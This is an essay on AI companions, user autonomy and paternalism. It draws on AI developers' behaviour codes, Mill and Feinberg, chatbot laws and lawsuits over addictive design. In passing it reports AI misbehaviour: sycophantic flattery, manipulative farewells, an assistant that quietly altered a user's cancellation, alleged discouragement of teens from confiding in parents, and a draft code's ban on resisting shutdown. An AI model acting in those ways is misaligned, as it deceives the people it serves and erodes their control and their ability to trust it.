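Anthropic's constitution comes closest to the philosophical accounts of autonomy. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", so a model can simply write the code for someone who only wants working code. The answer changes if the person has said she wants to improve. A model may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other support too. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Users also keep the right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks unwise, the model can object, but should then try to fix it the programmer's way.

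A model usually has to guess, often from one conversation, what a user would endorse on reflection. The constitution lists both sycophancy and paternalism as faults, and Askell and colleagues call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one". In many cases, the model could ask the user instead of guessing.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, announced a section called "Respect real-world ties", which is meant to prevent patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It is a root-level rule, so neither businesses that build on the model nor users can switch it off. This makes it firmer than Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement, but less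 responsive to a user who has thought it over and wants a close companion.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026 and opened it to public consultation. The 37-page code will guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It emphasizes human control over very powerful systems. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. These rules would help Nora stop an agent and see what it was doing, but they wouldn't help her end a late-night chat, because a model can accept every shutdown command and still be very hard to stop talking to.

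Written norms don't guarantee that a model will follow them, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own constitution. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a version that told models not to be sycophantic, and reported early results on how well models followed the spec. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for flattering users. The company has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Such testing is a stronger commitment than a written norm if a poor result can delay a release.

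For Anthropic, the most relevant evidence predates the published constitution. The conversations in which Claude wrote people's romantic messages for them took place in December 2025, and Sturgeon and colleagues tested even earlier models. Both provide a baseline for judging later models, but HumanAgencyBench and the constitution do not always have the same standards. An assistant that agrees to be a lonely person's friend loses points on HumanAgencyBench, but may be acting within the constitution if it also encourages the person to see other people.

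### Protection that people dislike

People tend to prefer assistants without forcing functions, clarifying questions or honest disagreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice, for example, most picked the sycophantic assistant. Even a well-meaning company may act on this preference. If an ordinary product test shows that users with a forcing prompt give lower ratings and come back less often than users without it, the company will have a reason to remove the prompt. If it keeps the prompt, it will lose some users to a competitor without one.

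The pressure can be explicit. Android Authority, citing reporting by 404 Media, described an internal Microsoft plan for its agent Scout in which the first of three phases was titled "Make people addicted". An unnamed employee objected that addiction was something "no product should be making a part of its build strategy". The heading may have been a careless way of saying "popular", and it doesn't show what the team went on to build. But Microsoft's own draft code puts human control first, and the code's rules on shutdown would not have prevented the plan.

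People may want a feature even if it annoys them while they are using the product. Participants in the social media experiment were willing to pay to keep their time limits, which did nothing except restrict their use. Users will call a limit annoying if a company asks them at 11.30 p.m., but may say it is worth paying for if asked on Sunday morning. So protective designs have a better chance in the market if users choose them when they set up the product, for purposes they name, and if the company judges the designs by whether people choose them again a month later. This approach reaches people who know they have a problem better than people who don't.

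Some products also have a buyer who isn't the user. A school pays for how well pupils do in exams, and a hospital pays for correct diagnoses, so both have reason to accept an assistant that its users find slightly irritating. Companion apps are bought by their users, who pay for how the conversation feels and learn about its other effects only later, if at all.

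## When may a developer or the law overrule a user's choice?

If the company or the state imposes a bedtime limit on Nora's use of her AI companion for her own good, that is paternalism, and it needs a justification that the same limit wouldn't need if she had set it herself. The best-known argument against paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's distinction

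Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Adults usually know their own circumstances better than officials do and care more about how their own lives go. They also develop judgement by using it.

Mill made an exception for people who don't know what they are doing. If a man starts to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

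In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed this exception into a general theory. Soft paternalism protects people from harmful choices that are not substantially voluntary, while hard paternalism protects competent adults from harmful choices they make voluntarily. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, but he allowed brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

Under this distinction, whether someone may interfere with a choice depends on whether the user's consent is valid. If Nora voluntarily renews her subscription on a Sunday morning, a soft paternalist must let her, even if the companion is bad for her. But if she sends a message at 11.30 p.m. because her judgement has shifted in a way she will disown in the morning, the app may pause to ask whether she wants to continue. Soft paternalism therefore gives much stronger support to pauses and easy exits than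 to a ban on the product.

Feinberg's standard also requires a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious and irreversible. An agent can reasonably ask Nora twice before it empties her savings account, but it has no reason to question her about a word game.

Soft paternalism is easy to abuse because few choices are fully voluntary. Someone who dislikes AI companions can point to loneliness, habit or advertising and present a ban as soft paternalism. Critics should defend such a ban openly as paternalism, just as Foddy and Savulescu demanded of critics in the heroin debate.

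Sarah Conly openly defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people predictably fail to pursue their own long-term goals, so the state may overrule their choices when doing so is effective, serves those goals, and does more good than harm. She would ban cigarettes on these grounds. Her argument is harder to apply to AI companions. Almost every smoker wants to avoid lung cancer, but people want different things from a companion, and the trials found little harm to the average adult over a few weeks.

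Mill treated people who profit from a choice differently from people who make it. He would let adults drink, but he called alcohol sellers' interest in encouraging excess "a real evil" that justified restrictions on the sellers. A company that measures its success by session length has a similar interest in encouraging overuse. A rule that bars AI companions from pleading with departing users restricts the company but leaves Nora free to talk all night.

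### What a developer may refuse

A company needs less justification than a state to limit users' choices, because declining to sell something isn't force. It can refuse to offer romantic companions, much as a bookshop can refuse to stock a novel, and users can go elsewhere, though this is harder for people who have become attached to a product. In February 2023, Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play. Many users were distressed and said their companions' personalities had changed overnight. The next month, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Luka was entitled to remove the feature, but because it had encouraged users' attachment, it owed them at least a warning and an explanation.

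How a company overrules its users also matters. If an assistant openly declines to write Nora's cruel message, she can write it herself. Quietly softening the message takes the decision away without her knowledge, which isn't acceptable even with good intentions. The assistant in Yang's experiment made this kind of change when it turned a cancellation into a suspension.

Companies have mixed motives for restricting users. A daily limit, for example, may protect users while also reducing the company's computing costs. A company should therefore say what it restricts and why, and let adults lift any restriction that protects only themselves. They should not be able to lift restrictions that protect other people, because a user cannot waive someone else's privacy.

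### Children

Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". In a 1980 essay, Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should preserve options children will need when they grow up, even if the children now want otherwise. If a 13-year-old gives up her friends for an AI companion, the adult she becomes may lose the most, so her parents can step in without first proving that her use is compulsive.

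Competence grows gradually, though. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission on technology, notes that minors are not all alike. A 17-year-old can decide to get help with algebra, even if she shouldn't decide alone to start a sexual role-play.

For minors, the usual solution is to let a parent decide. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI requires users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. A parent's permission at sign-up has the same weakness as an adult's click on "I agree", and the parent sees less of what happens afterwards. In a lawsuit Levy describes, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents things they have told the chatbot. If this is true, ChatGPT weakens the parental supervision that OpenAI's terms depend on.

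Two bills in the US Congress, both described by JCOTS, would give parents different roles. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions, which would overrule parents as well as children. The KIDS Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by August 2026, would require online platforms to offer parental controls and would require chatbots to remind minors to take a break after three hours.

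### Rules that rely on disclosure

Mill thought the state could require a warning label on poison, because no buyer could wish not to know that it was poisonous. Many chatbot laws work on the same principle. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice when a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

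By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws, and most of the proposals that JCOTS reviewed included regular disclosures. Such notices are easy to provide and help meet the information condition for consent. But most users already know that they are talking to a machine, and in the experiments on sycophancy, telling people this with a label did not reduce sycophancy's effect on their judgement. Telling users what the company trains the system to achieve would be more useful.

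Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* that disclosure assumes a "rational actor" who can use the information, even though an AI companion gradually weakens the user's ability to decide. They propose "vulnerability governance", which would add friction and ways to correct mistakes throughout the relationship.

A single notice can't deal with an influence that develops over months. But if companion users in general are not rational actors, they can't validly choose either to keep a companion or to leave one. Friction can be justified without that premise, because some sessions last longer than the user wants.

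### Rules against manipulation

European law also prohibits some kinds of influence outright. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when:

- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour;
- the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
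- the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The same article bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and cause similar harm. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Users can't waive this protection by accepting terms of service, which is reasonable because a company shouldn't be able to defend manipulation with consent that the manipulation produced. But the ban is narrow. An emotional farewell that keeps someone chatting for another minute or so, as in the experiment with the companion Jessie, is hardly significant harm. A regulator might add up a year of such farewells, but would still have to show what the user would otherwise have done. It is also debatable whether "purposefully"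 covers a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone at the company intending it.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The ban doesn't require proof of harm. Its examples include repeatedly asking for a choice that the user has already made, and making it harder to cancel a service than to subscribe. The ban doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU consumer and data protection law. It applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, which includes a social media feed but may exclude a private conversation with a chatbot, where a manipulative reply can be more personal.

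### Rules on the product itself

Some rules apply whatever the user has agreed to. New York and California require operators of AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Feinberg's theory supports this requirement well, because a crisis is a reason to doubt that a choice is voluntary, and the possible harm is irreversible.

SB 243 does much less about engagement. An early version would have restricted unpredictable rewards, but California's legislature dropped that provision. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry won changes such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

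China's internet regulator proposed much broader rules in December 2025. Its draft on human-like AI services would bar providers from designing them to replace social contact or induce dependence. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours and let them leave when they ask, which would rule out many of the replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. The draft would also make providers assess users' emotions and how dependent they are. To do this, a company would have to monitor private conversations closely, which would give it the information it needed to exploit those users.

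In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive features (infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations) breached the Digital Services Act. The Commission relied on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so it did not have to show that any particular user had watched involuntarily. It also thought that users could dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools too easily. TikTok can contest the finding, which does not settle whether it broke the law.

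The stricter a product rule is, the more voluntary choices it overrules. Suppose 100 adults are still talking to an AI companion after two hours, and 30 of them would rather stop. A fixed limit would help those 30 but overrule the other 70. A reminder might help only 15, but it would delay the rest by just a few seconds. A soft paternalist would therefore usually prefer the reminder for adults, even if it prevents less unwanted use.

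JCOTS recommends a compromise based on defaults. Everyone would get break reminders every two hours and be able to leave without obstacles. Chatbots would limit sycophancy and avoid romantic conversation unless the user opted in. Opting in requires people to make a choice, though it doesn't prove that the choice is voluntary.

### Verdicts and settlements over addictive design

The main American court cases began with social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of them to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, known as Kaley or K.G.M., was 20 and had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes how her lawyers avoided Section 230, a federal law that generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. They argued that the design itself, including infinite scroll, autoplay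 and constant notifications, was defective.

The jury awarded 3 million dollars in compensation and 3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. In June the judge rejected requests for a new trial, and in July Meta and YouTube appealed (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*).

Kaley's willingness to use the apps did not protect the companies. The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her problems and whether defective design caused the distress. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came closest to arguing from consent when he asked why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience. On the model of impulsive and reflective selves, they may continue because they find it hard to stop. The companies had a better argument about causation, because Kaley's medical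 records indicated abuse at home and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The verdict offers little guidance about adults, because Kaley started using the apps as a small child.

New Mexico sued Meta on different grounds. In March, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He found that Meta intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to keep people on its platforms longer (Volack and Zahn, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*).

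According to Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the judge did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll. He reasoned that restricting only Meta would harm the company because its competitors use the same features. He instead limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. This restricts teenagers' time but leaves in place the features that make it hard to stop. Meta said it would appeal.

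The judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. A factory's neighbours never agreed to breathe its smoke, so the comparison works fairly well for children, who cannot give valid consent to the risk. Extending it to adults would be dangerous, because if every harm people risk for themselves counts as pollution, Mill's distinction between harming oneself and harming others disappears.

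Later in August, Meta agreed to settle with 48 states for up to 18 billion dollars (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*). The deal, which needed court approval, includes a two-hour daily limit for young users that only a parent can lift, and an end to push notifications during school hours. Meta will release about 30 per cent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay the same amount between them. This condition suits Meta, but it also addresses a real problem, since if only one company protects its users, it may lose them to rivals.

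Judges chose some of the thousands of social media addiction cases to test what juries would decide, but more of these test cases have settled than reached trial. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) describes two teenagers' case against Snap, which was due for trial in November. TikTok, YouTube and Meta had already settled with them, and Snap settled the week opening statements were due. Two groups of more than 3,000 cases each are still in the courts. Settlements involve no admission of liability and set no precedent, so they leave open how courts should treat a user's consent.

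### Lawsuits over chatbots

OpenAI has relied on its terms of use in a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, who was 16. His parents filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* in San Francisco, with claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its rules against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

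OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is weak as a claim about consent. Users who agree not to use a product in a certain way don't thereby accept the risk that it will respond badly if they do. A company can also predict that some people in crisis will break such a rule, and Adam was a minor. OpenAI's argument about causation could succeed even if this one fails.

In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another wrongful-death case, which concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The decision does not establish that OpenAI is liable.

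The states' cases against OpenAI rely heavily on claims of deception. Florida sued in June 2026, claiming that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT leads people to believe it has clinical expertise. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought separate suits under their consumer protection laws. According to Levy, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while seeming compassionate. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young people, provides break reminders and will keep improving the model. It added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though we can learn little from an average about the few who spend hours.

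California followed in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, faces similar cases. Pennsylvania sued it over a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", and Kentucky sued it over design features that the state says hook minors.

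Deception claims leave users more choice than the other legal theories do. They imply that people lacked the facts they needed to consent, and an adult who learns those facts can still decide to use the product. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on what users knew or wanted, so a state that wins one could obtain restrictions that no user can waive.

### The case against regulation

Critics say many of these laws and lawsuits are part of a moral panic. One is Ambrose (2026), who wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent deaths and acts of violence show a need for effective rules, but thinks legislators are copying measures that already failed on social media. Ambrose opposes mandatory time limits, bans for minors and the "addiction" narrative,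 and recommends parental controls, more research and standards for conversations about suicide.

The critics are right that the evidence is thin. JCOTS itself finds little support for general claims about which design features cause emotional harm. But it argues that governments waited too long to act on social media, partly because companies held the relevant data, so chatbot companies should have to report on risks and incidents. A rule also needs more evidence if it would do more harm should it prove unnecessary. A ban therefore needs more evidence than a required exit button, because an unnecessary ban takes away something people value and an unnecessary button does almost no harm.

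Age checks are a harder problem, because a company that treats children differently has to know which users are children, and it may have to ask every adult for identification too. Someone who discusses depression with an AI companion under a false name would have to give a real one. Huamani and Schuettler quote a law professor, Peter Ormerod, who thinks age verification can protect privacy but "is not easy". They also report that federal privacy law prevents Meta from applying its age-verification tools to children under 13.

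Ambrose proposes that parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps could read without collecting more personal information. The flag would help only children whose parents turn it on. Another way to reduce the need for age checks is to give everyone the protections that barely inconvenience adults, such as a crisis protocol and an easy exit. Companies would then have to check ages only for features like sexual role-play.

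Free speech is a serious obstacle to laws that restrict chatbots in the United States. JCOTS notes an unresolved debate over whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write and whether users have a right to read it. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not resolve the question.

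The distinction between design and content, which helped Kaley's lawyers, is also less clear for chatbots. On Instagram, a court can separate the scrolling from the posts. A companion chatbot's affection or flattery is made of words, so a rule against it looks like a rule about speech. A required exit button or a default that users can change is easier to defend, because users still decide what to read.

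Lonely adults may have the most to lose from strict rules. In a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, cited by JCOTS, 14 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Someone who is housebound may have nobody else to talk to at night, and banning companion chatbots wouldn't change that. The experiments that found relief from loneliness and those that found dependence were both short.

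Most of the rules discussed here would let such a person keep their companion but change how it behaves when they try to leave. Some would go further, such as the GUARD Act, which would require every companion user to open an account and verify their age. If a law made all companions colder because some people become dependent on them, people who use them without trouble would lose something they had validly chosen, even though a default or a pause might have protected the dependent users almost as well.
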